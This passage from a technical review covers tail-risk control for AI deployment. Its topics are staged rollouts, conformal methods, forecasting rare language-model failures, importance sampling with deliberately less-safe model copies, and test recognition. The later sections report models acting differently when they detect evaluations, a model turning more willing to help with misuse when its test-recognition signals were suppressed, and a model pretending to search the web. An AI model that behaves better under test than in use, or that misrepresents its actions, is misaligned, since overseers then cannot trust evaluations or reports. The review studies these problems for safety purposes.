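A second experiment controlled expected shortfall (ES) at 90%. It used the unbalanced data, in which only 6.4% of applicants defaulted, and gave each default a random cost between 0 and 1. With fewer defaulters, the sensitivity fell to at most 0.205. The limit was 0.25, Δα was 0.12 and each batch had 10,000 applications. The theorem requires a guard rate of at least 2.05 here. The published paths used 2, which is slightly too low, but all of them ended within the target range.

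That range is lenient. If the system approved everyone, 6.4% of applicants would default at an average cost of 0.5, and ES at 90% would be 0.064 × 0.5/0.1 = 0.32. A limit of 0.25 is more than three quarters of this maximum. The experiment shows that the procedure can control a common, bounded loss, but it did not test a strict limit on a rare one.

### Why extreme losses leave so little room

The guard rate rose from 0.205 to 2.05 because, by the Wasserstein bound given earlier, ES at level β can change by up to 1/(1−β) times as much as the expected loss. The table shows the effect on a rollout where the sensitivity is 0.205 and the lender always has 0.05 of its limit left for the guard.

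| Risk measure | Guard rate needed | Largest step | Steps to lower the threshold by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.205 | 0.24 | 3 |
| ES at 90% | 2.05 | 0.024 | 21 |
| ES at 99% | 20.5 | 0.0024 | 205 |
| ES at 99.9% | 205 | 0.00024 | 2,050 |

With 10,000 applications per step, the last rollout would need more than 20 million applications. A lower sensitivity would reduce that number, and rare harms often have a lower sensitivity, as in the drop from 1.38 to 0.205. But the lender would have to justify the lower figure, and has few rare harms from which to estimate it.

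Li and colleagues' theorem allows a smaller guard under a stronger assumption. If changing the threshold can worsen each level of loss only by a limited amount, the factor of 1/(1−β) disappears. This assumption might hold for a system that adds a small processing cost to every payment, but it doesn't hold for fraud, where a payment that would have cost nothing now costs the full amount M.

The sampling margin grows too. Suppose the bank in the payment example wants to keep ES at 99% below 0.5M, which means keeping the probability of a fraudulent approval below 0.005. If it allows for 100 steps and wants 90% confidence overall, a batch of 10,000 payments gives a sampling margin of about 0.23M. That is nearly half the limit, and it doesn't include any allowance for how fraudsters might respond. A batch of a million payments cuts the margin to about 0.023M.

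### Reusing old records for a new policy

A rollout also changes what the system itself does, and a bank can estimate part of that effect from old records. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and reweights that policy's records to match a new policy. Each record's weight is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy would.

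Suppose clerks approve half of all payments of a certain kind. In 1,000 records, they approved 500 payments, 5 of which were fraudulent. A new system would approve 90%, so each approval gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each payment the clerks held gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimated rate of fraudulent approvals rises from 0.5% to 5 × 1.8/1,000 = 0.9%. As a precaution, the method adds one imaginary fraudulent payment with the largest weight, which raises the estimate to about 1.08%.

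If the limit is 1%, the new system fails. But the bank can use a blend of the two policies, which caps each of the new system's probabilities at a set multiple of the clerks'. In this example, a multiple of 1 cuts the probability of approving a payment from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves the probability of holding it at 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.83 and 0.17. The estimate for the blend is just under 1%, so it passes.

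Prinster and colleagues raise the cap from its safest value and stop at the first failure, rather than estimating the risk of many blends and choosing the boldest one that looks safe. Choosing that way would be biased, because it favours blends whose estimated risk happens to be too low. The method's guarantee holds on average over possible sets of records, so some individual deployments can exceed the limit. The guarantee also weakens if the chosen cap depends heavily on single records. In the example, if swapping one record changed the cap by 1% on average, the guaranteed limit would rise from 1% to about 2%. The theorem applies to exact weights, which take too much computation, so the researchers' program approximates them.

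In one experiment, as a stand-in for designing molecules, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols, some of which broke the task's rules. Without control, the share of invalid proposals soon passed 80%. Limiting that share, with tolerances above 60%, slightly improved the best result, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Another experiment, on choosing training data, used a tolerance of 20%. These experiments show that limiting risk need not reduce performance, but their tolerances are far above any acceptable rate of serious harm.

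Reweighting assumes that the environment stays the same and only the system's actions change. It can estimate what happens if the bank's system approves more of today's payments, but it doesn't account for fraudsters sending different ones. It also assumes that clerks chose at random among payments that look alike in the records. If they held the ones that seemed suspicious for reasons nobody wrote down, the held payments contain more fraud than the approved ones, and the estimate of fraud is too low.

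### Plans that change how others behave

Robots that move among people change the behavior they are trying to predict, because a pedestrian reacts to how a car drives. Two papers from November 2025 adapt conformal prediction to this setting. Conformal prediction uses the errors of past predictions to set a margin that new errors will stay within with a chosen probability. A car can predict a pedestrian's path, draw a safety zone around it, and plan a route that stays outside the zone. But a new route changes how the pedestrian walks, so past errors may no longer predict new ones well.

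Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a zone large enough to be safe. The car drives the same plan many times, and the researchers find the radius, q, that would have contained about 90% of the pedestrian's paths. Before changing the plan, they add a margin for the pedestrian's response to the change. If r is the current radius and q is smaller, their simpler rule gives

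new radius = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

κ measures how strongly a change in the radius affects the prediction errors by changing the plan and, in turn, the pedestrian's response. In a simulation with small drones, the first radius was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update it had shrunk to about 1 metre.

In the car simulation with the extra margin, the pedestrian stayed inside the zone at least as often as the 90% target required. Without the margin, the share fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the plan had stopped changing much. In the drone simulation, none of the rules led to collisions, with or without the margin. But this was a weak test of safety, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and barely changed their behaviour.

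The safety guarantee applies to each round separately. In the simulations, each round had up to a 5% chance of misleading data. Over 20 rounds those chances could add up to 100%, so the paper's settings give no guarantee for a long rollout as a whole. Li and colleagues avoid this by dividing δ among the steps. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also prove that the radius settles if κ is below 1/3. It also settled for the drones, whose κ of 0.6 is outside that range. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a less demanding inequality for rounds in which the zone shrinks. For κ = 0.6, it implies that the distance from the final radius falls by at least a quarter in each such round, apart from sampling error.

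*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a similar loop but guarantees safety only at the end. The vehicle drives, the researchers recalculate its safety margin from the new data, and it drives again with a mixture of the old and new margins. The loop stops when the margin barely changes. At that point the policy produces the same behaviour that its margin assumes, which makes it performatively stable. Such a policy exists, and the loop finds it, if each change in behaviour leads to a smaller change in the next round.

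The loop starts with no safety margin. In the simulation with two vehicles, this first policy crashed in 43% of trials. The final versions reached their goal without a collision in 96.5% and 97.0% of 200 trials, and crashed in one and three trials. A vehicle that had set its margin only once never crashed, but it was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck, and it reached its goal in 90.5% of trials.

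With three vehicles, the one-off margin was instead too small. It missed the other vehicles' true positions 40% of the time, against a target of 10%. The loop reduced this to 11% or less. But when the researchers let the simpler version of the loop continue, its margins started changing again, so a rollout that looks settled after four rounds may still be unstable.

Starting with an unsafe policy does no harm in a simulator, where crashes injure no one. A company that did the same on real roads would injure people before it reached the policy that the guarantee covers. A stable policy also isn't necessarily a good one, as the earlier retraining example showed.

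### Fitting a model of the responses

All these methods give information about one setting at a time. The alternative is to estimate the distribution map D(θ), then calculate a tail measure for settings that nobody has deployed. Kurbucz does this with adaptive conditional residual sampling, which runs a simulator once at each of several hundred settings and fits a model of how the typical outcome and the spread vary with the setting.

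The remaining errors serve as scenarios for every other setting. For example, if the model predicts a loss of 10 with a spread of 2 at one setting and the simulator produces a loss of 16, the error is three spreads above the prediction. At another setting, with a predicted loss of 14 and a spread of 4, the same error gives a scenario with a loss of 14 + 3 × 4 = 26. Each run therefore adds information about the tail at every setting, whereas a stepwise rollout needs a new batch of runs at each step.

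The method then looks for the setting with the lowest sum of expected cost and 0.7 times ES at 95%, and refines its best candidates with more simulator runs. Kurbucz scored the results on a scale where 0 is the best known setting and 100 is the average of random ones. On 60 artificial problems the method averaged 11.8, compared with 22.3 to 42.3 for five alternatives. On three problems kept aside for a final test it averaged 13.5, the same as a simple local search from random starting points.

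Most of the accuracy came from the later simulator runs. On the 60 artificial problems, the setting that looked best in the fitted model had a median score of 23.9, and refining it with those runs lowered this to 0.5. A bank has no simulator that reproduces real fraudsters, so it would have to use the fitted model's choice or refine that choice on real customers.

The fitted model also assumes that the tail only moves and stretches as the setting changes, so it can't represent a system that fails in a new way beyond a certain setting. The hardest problem for all the methods was an investment portfolio in which concentrated holdings made a crash more likely, and there the full method still had a median score of 16 to 20. A fitted model can compare distant settings quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that risk stays under a limit while the bank is learning. Stepwise rollout does guarantee this,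 and it requires only a bound on how fast risk can change.

### When the sensitivity is unknown

That limit is the weakest part of the guarantee. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from knowledge of the field. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues can calculate a bound from the equations of motion, but it grows exponentially with the length of the plan and soon becomes too large to be useful. They also describe estimating the sensitivity by trying a range of settings and taking the steepest change between any two. This lowers the confidence of the guarantee by the chance that the estimate is wrong. It also requires trying settings before anyone knows whether they are safe.

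A rollout provides some evidence along the way about whether the guard is high enough. In the lender example, the response added about 0.04 when the threshold fell by 0.054, a rate of roughly 0.7 per unit. A rate clearly above 2 would have shown that the guard was too low, but a rate below 2 does not show that it will be high enough for the next step, because applicants may respond more strongly at lower thresholds.

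Small steps make this check less informative. If the measured loss could be wrong by 0.03, the estimated rate over a step of 0.054 could be wrong by about 0.6. Over a step of 0.0024, the size the earlier table gives for ES at 99%, the rate could be wrong by more than 12. Larger batches reduce the error but slow the rollout.

### When there is no safe place to start

The lender can start by sending every application to a human. A self-driving car can start with a very wide safety zone, but if the zone is too wide, the car may have no route. Prinster and colleagues accept any existing policy as a starting point if its risk is below the limit, but someone has to establish that it is, which takes a long record when the harm is rare.

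A starting point can also stop being safe to return to. If clerks lose practice while the AI system handles most payments, sending everything back to them won't restore the old error rate. Even a temporary loss of skill, which the colonoscopy studies do not rule out, would affect the clerks' work just when the bank needed them. The bank can reduce this risk by having clerks regularly handle some payments without the system.

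### Late responses and sudden jumps

Li and colleagues' guarantee assumes that each batch already reflects people's response to the current threshold. Suppose instead that applicants take three steps to respond fully. After the first step the measured loss looks low, so the procedure removes the safety margin for that step and moves again. If each step is 0.05 and τ is 2, then after three steps the responses still to come may add 0.30 to the loss, which equals the whole limit.

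A lender that knows the longest delay can correct for this by measuring the guard from the last threshold whose effects have fully appeared. The rollout then takes about three times as long. For responses that take years, such as changes in regulation or in how hospitals train doctors, the wait may be longer than the system's useful life. The guarantee from Li and colleagues does not cover outcomes that depend on earlier deployments, though they mention research by Brown and colleagues on that case.

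Tipping points are worse, because no finite guard rate covers a jump. Taking smaller steps, the natural precaution, reduces the reserve. With τ at 2, the lender sets aside 0.10 for applicants' response to a step of 0.05, but only 0.02 for a step of 0.01. If applicants' behaviour tips and adds 0.20 to the average loss, the first reserve falls short by 0.10 and the second by 0.18. The lender could set aside a fixed amount for a jump at every step if it knew how large a jump could be.

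A careful rollout can also fail to reveal a sudden jump in harm before it happens. At the German petrol stations, margins rose only once every local competitor had the pricing software. If an authority had let stations adopt it one at a time and checked prices after each adoption, it would have found nothing wrong until the last station in an area had the software.

### Harm that cannot be undone

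Small steps still let the operator notice a problem early and go back, for example by turning off a fraud filter. But a developer who has published a model's weights can't go back, because other people keep their copies. Going back also doesn't work if the response to a system continues after the system is removed.

The procedure also measures harm by allowing some of it to occur. Suppose a bank's limit is one fraudulent approval per 1,000 payments, and each step uses 10,000 payments. A system at the limit will approve about ten fraudulent payments per step, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. If a single fraud is large enough to close the bank, the rollout can stay within its limit and still close the bank at the first step where the fraud rate reaches that limit.

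A much stricter limit requires much more data. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a disaster is at most one in a million per use, the bank would need about three million uses without a disaster, and it would need that many again at every step. Even then, the result would describe only the responses that had already arrived.

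## Can tests forecast failures too rare to appear in them?

A system that passes every test may have passed some narrowly. A count of failures doesn't capture this, so the bank's 3,000 harmless tests could show only that p was at most 0.001. If the bank could also measure how close each test came to a fraudulent approval, it might be able to forecast failures that none of its tests had produced.

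### Extending a line past the last test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting language model failures too rare to appear in tests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Let q be the probability that a particular request gets that harmful answer. A tester can measure q even when it is one in a million, because the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

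The tester converts each q into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log q).

The score rises with q and can take any value, so a line extended on this scale never leads to a probability above 1. Write ψ(n) for the score that one request in n exceeds. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of that share tends to fall along a straight line as the score rises:

log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b, with a negative.

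Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Rearranging the line gives the forecast for any larger number of requests:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel, the share of draws above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy and experiment that the scores belong to this type, but they have no proof.

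Suppose the bank tests its payment system, which uses a language model, on 1,000 attempted frauds, and the system holds every one. The ten highest scores lie on a line where one attempt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of approval, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. This gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52.

| Attempts, n | Score that one attempt in n exceeds | Chance of approval at that score |
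|---|---|---|
| 100 (from tests) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (from tests) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 10,000,000 (forecast) | −0.60 | 16% |

The riskiest of 100,000 attempts should therefore have about a 1.7% chance of being approved. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 is approved is higher, about 12%, because any of the others could be approved too. More than 90% of that risk comes from the riskiest 0.1% of attempts, and a test set of 1,000 contains about one of those.

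To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that Claude models would answer with a particular harmful sentence. When they used a test set of 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

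Across those sizes, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

For the bank, even a tenfold error is large. If p is 0.001, an estimate ten times too low gives a 99% expected shortfall (ES) of 0.01M, and one ten times too high gives M. The experiments also extrapolated to at most a thousand times the size of the test set, whereas a popular system may handle billions of requests.

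### Why the forecast can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error in the forecast of the highest score into parts. For a large test set, and for tails that are not too far from a straight line,

forecast − actual ≈ rank error + curvature error − missing-kind error.

The rank error arises because the highest scores in a random sample may be unusually high or low by chance. Its distribution is the same for every model apart from scale. With ten scores and the usual way of assigning ranks, this error makes forecasts too high on average.

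Curvature depends on the model. The forecast is too high if the true scores rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster.

The missing-kind error arises when the system meets a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose one in 5,000 attempted frauds uses a forged invoice, and the bank's system approves forged invoices half the time. A test set of 1,000 attempts has an 82% chance of containing no forged invoices, and the line through the other scores does not account for them. Among 100,000 attempts, about 20 will use forged invoices, and about ten of those will succeed.

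Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low for a set of prompts only eight times as large as the test set.

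The test prompts in that case were a random sample of the whole set, so a change in what users typed cannot explain the error. Jones and colleagues had fewer underestimates, perhaps because a language model wrote all the requests on a given topic from the same instructions. Real users' prompts are more varied, so a small sample is more likely to miss rare kinds.

### Training a model to be forecastable

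If a model's scores on common inputs reveal nothing about its scores on rare ones, a better line won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small part, which stands in for the tests, and a large part, which stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the small part and compare it with the highest scores in the large part:

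loss = sum of w × (forecast score − actual score)².

The sum covers the scores beyond the range of the small part, and the weights w make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. Training reduces this loss, with a penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour.

Training a model to be easier to forecast can make it more dangerous. Suppose the line predicts a worst case of 1% and the actual worst case is 5%. Training could close the gap by lowering the actual worst case, or by raising the test scores until the line predicts 5%. Schwarzer and Niekum rule out the second route by blocking the part of each adjustment that would raise an input's risk score. When they trained without this safeguard, and with a single fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

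The safeguard reduces this danger but does not remove it. All inputs share the same model weights, so an adjustment that lowers one input's score can raise another's. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore measured the risk of every trained model separately.

The first main experiment was a game in which a language model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. The training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training and a simple correction to the forecasts each cut it by a factor of less than 6. The training lowered the highest probability of a leak about as much as ordinary safety training did.

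In the second, a program had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to do the task better cut it by a factor of 15. The new method was ahead only when the researchers added the simple correction to both, with a factor of 52 against 26 for ordinary training. Squaring also makes these gains look larger than they are. A 60-fold cut in squared error makes the typical error about 8 times smaller, and a 14-fold cut makes it about 4 times smaller.

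Results on the real toxic prompts were weaker. The first training runs ruined the models' replies. A gentler version, which limits how far any score can move, left ordinary replies intact and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Goodhart's law also applies to training against a risk score. The password score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. This is good evidence that training didn't just delay the leaks in this game, though the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

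### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation. The tester samples from an altered distribution in which failures are frequent, then weights each result by its original probability divided by its probability under the altered distribution. Prinster and colleagues apply the same kind of weight to old records.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 attempts, and a deliberately unsafe copy gives the same harmful answers in 20% of attempts. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful. If each harmful answer is given a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, the estimate of the original model's failure rate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. A tester who took 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

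In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the unsafe copy by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals, which makes it less likely to refuse. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They also showed that one answer per request is weak evidence of how safe a model is. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness.

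The main advantage of importance sampling over Jones and colleagues' line is that it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. But it works only if the unsafe copy fails in the same ways as the original. If the original occasionally gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy almost never gives, the sample will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error. Angell and colleagues' version also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

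Schwarzer and Niekum object that importance sampling deliberately produces many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. This objection matters little for text that nobody will act on, but it matters more for an agent that can move money or change files, which a tester would have to run in a closed environment.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, combine the two approaches. They blend a model with a less safe copy, measure how often harmful answers occur in blends where they are common, and extend the trend in a straight line to the original model. Their method was as good as plain sampling at identifying the requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts, and it used up to 30 times fewer samples. The test measured only how well the method sorts requests, so it does not show how accurate the estimated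 probabilities are. They tried the method on one small model and note that the straight trend may not hold elsewhere.

These methods estimate the risk of one request at a time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead applies importance sampling to the inputs, favouring those most likely to trigger a chosen output. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail on 0.1% to 0.01% of inputs.

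A tester can also narrow the search in stages (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026). To estimate how often a prompt causes an extremely long answer, the tester keeps the prompts that produced the longest answers, generates similar prompts, selects again in the same way, and multiplies the shares that pass each stage. If 10% pass the first stage, 10% the second and 5% the third, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005. This can take as few as 200 queries and requires no access to the model's weights. However, a mathematical rule generates the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

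### What a launch does to the forecast

Jones and colleagues' forecast relies on three assumptions, and people's responses to a launch can break any of them.

| Assumption | How a response to the launch can break it | What the tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| The highest scores follow a straight line | Attackers favour inputs more strongly the riskier they are, which bends the tail | A method that needs no line, such as importance sampling |
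| The test set contains every relevant kind of input | Users or attackers invent new kinds | Examples of the new kinds |
| Inputs in use follow the same distribution as the tests | Existing kinds become more or less common | The new proportions, or a sample from actual use |

When deployment changes the inputs, it always breaks the third assumption, and that alone can ruin the forecast. Suppose fraudsters learn which payments the bank's system is most likely to approve, and send the riskiest 0.1% of payments 100 times as often. The line keeps its slope and no new kind of payment appears. But 100,000 payments now contain as many of these risky ones as 10 million did before, so the riskiest has a 16% chance of approval instead of 1.7%. The bank had expected a 12% chance of a single loss, and should now expect about a dozen losses.

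Small changes in the wording of a harmful request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues often saw changes this large when they had another language model reword harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the wording most likely to get a harmful answer. An attacker who tries 25 wordings and keeps the best one has a much higher chance of success than a test of only the original wording would indicate.

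Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they divided the requests at random, so almost every request in the 70% had other versions of itself in the 30%. The result shows that the method works when the distribution does not change.

Measuring the overall difference between two distributions doesn't solve the problem either. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be very close in Wasserstein distance and still have extreme scores that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. They did train a model successfully when the test inputs were milder than those in deployment. The mismatch had raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83, and training cut it by a factor of about 59. But they needed samples from the deployment distribution, and before the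 first launch the bank has no samples that show how fraudsters will respond.

The closest substitute for data from a model's own launch is data from an earlier one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between real users and earlier versions of ChatGPT, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and compared those rates with the rates after release.

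For GPT-5.4, these forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous version. They were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

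Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also measured how much of the error came from changes in the conversations. After GPT-5.4's release, they ran it on conversations from its own deployment and from its predecessor's, and compared the results. Changes in the conversations alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the simulated and real software.

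A factor of 2.5 is small for this field, and it includes any change that the launch caused. It is good evidence that ordinary users change their habits little between versions of a chatbot, but weak evidence about a bank replacing clerks with software for the first time, or about attackers looking for the new system's flaws. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

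The simulation is also unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Importance sampling could help, but only with failures that old conversations can trigger.

None of these methods can show how people will respond before anyone has responded, but they could make a stepwise rollout safer. At each step, the bank could fit the line to the latest scores and stop if the forecast became too high, without waiting for losses. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest monitoring the highest scores during deployment.

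### When the model recognises the test

A test can also mislead because the model behaves differently in it. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. To estimate risk from test results, evaluators need to know how much, if at all, recognizing a test changes the model's failure rate.

Models are good at recognising tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on a more varied collection. Given one test and one real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, with ties counted as half.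 Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

Models with this ability do not necessarily act on it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested the effect of adding a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The added sentence caused a large reduction in the measured bias in almost all the models, but such an explicit announcement is a stronger cue than most tests give.

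*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that altered models' recognition of tests more directly. Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models took covert actions by inserting or removing reasoning about being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal signals and found effects that differed in size and direction from model to model. But when Knecht and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of models with public weights to insert or remove statements about being tested, the models' answers changed little, if at all.

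The effect may also depend on the behaviour being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of a report by the AI developer Anthropic on its model Claude Mythos Preview, says the model became more willing to help with misuse when researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising tests. Its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Correcting all test results by the same factor would therefore be wrong.

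Some evaluators have decided that they can't interpret certain results. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's responses often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests, and the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another model for a similar reason.

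The possible error is easy to calculate if one assumes the failure rates. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses when it takes the situation for a test, and once in 1,000 otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured failure rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000109.

If it mistakes 5% of real uses for tests, the true rate in use is

0.05 × 0.0001 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.000955.

The tests underestimate the risk almost ninefold, no matter how many the tester runs. If each failure causes a loss of M, they would give a 99% expected shortfall of about 0.01M instead of 0.1M. Tests can also overestimate the risk because, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out, a model may behave worse in a simulation if it detects that its actions there have no consequences.

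Extending a line to larger numbers does not help, because the scores come from the same tests. In Schwarzer and Niekum's terms, inputs that do not look like tests are a kind of input almost entirely missing from the test set. Importance sampling has the same weakness if the tester uses recognisable prompts.

Tests built from real conversations largely avoid the problem. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's conversations, but they can use public ones, such as WildChat. When the researchers repeated their forecasts with WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. It contains only chats, so it can't replace records of agents that use tools or approve payments.

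## What can be said when only a range of distributions is known?

Before launching its AI payment system, a bank cannot know how fraudsters will respond. It may still have reason to believe that p, the probability of a fraudulent approval, will be between 0.0005 and 0.004. An ambiguity set is a set of distributions, any of which might be the true one. The bank's set contains one distribution for each value of p in that range.

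### Judging an action by its worst expected result

The best-known rule for choosing with such a set comes from *Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989). The decision-maker finds each action's lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set, then picks the action for which this is highest. For losses, this means picking the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if by this rule. Their new condition was that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome doesn't change which one the person prefers.

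Suppose clerks would approve fraudulent payments with a probability between 0.002 and 0.0025. The worst-case expected loss is 0.0025M for the clerks and 0.004M for the AI system, so the maxmin rule keeps the clerks, even though the AI system might turn out four times better. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts this rule with a stricter test, under which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. Neither option passes that test here, so it doesn't rank them. The maxmin rule always gives an answer, but it ignores everything except each option's worst case.

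The statistician Peter Walley described sets of distributions in terms of prices. The lower expectation of a gamble is the highest price at which someone is sure they would buy it, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which they would sell it. These are the lowest and highest expected values across the set of distributions. Suppose a contract pays M if the system approves a fraudulent payment. An insurer who accepted the bank's range would pay at most 0.0005M for this contract and charge at least 0.004M to issue it. At prices in between, the insurer would do neither. Bruno de Finetti's classic theory of probability rules this out because it assumes that anyone unwilling to buy at a price must be willing to sell at it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Each expectation can be calculated from the other, since the lower expectation of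 a gain is minus the upper expectation of the matching loss (De Cooman, in *Imprecise probabilities*, derives both from the bets a person would accept).

A range of expected values omits some of the information in the set of distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* makes this point about such summaries in general. Suppose a software update cuts fraud by 10% whatever the value of p, so that the range for p moves from 0.0005–0.004 to 0.00045–0.0036. The ranges overlap almost completely, but the update is better under every distribution. A bank should therefore compare its options under each distribution separately. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, warned that even full sets of probabilities may not be informative enough for some purposes.

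New information can also widen a range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the bank knows that 1% of payments are fraudulent. It adds a warning flag that marks half of all payments, but doesn't know how the flag relates to fraud. All the fraud might be among the marked payments, or none of it. Once a clerk sees whether a payment has the flag, the probability of fraud could be anything from 0 to 2% in either case, so the worst case has doubled. The bank can avoid this by deciding beforehand to treat both kinds of payment alike until it has learned what the flag means. Bradley, in a thesis at the London School of Economics, defends sets of probabilities against the problem of dilation, but reaches largely negative conclusions about climate decisions.

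### Expected shortfall as a worst case

Expected shortfall (ES) already involves an ambiguity set. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use this version of the definition:

ES(β) = the highest expected loss over all distributions that make no outcome more than 1/(1−β) times as likely as the original does.

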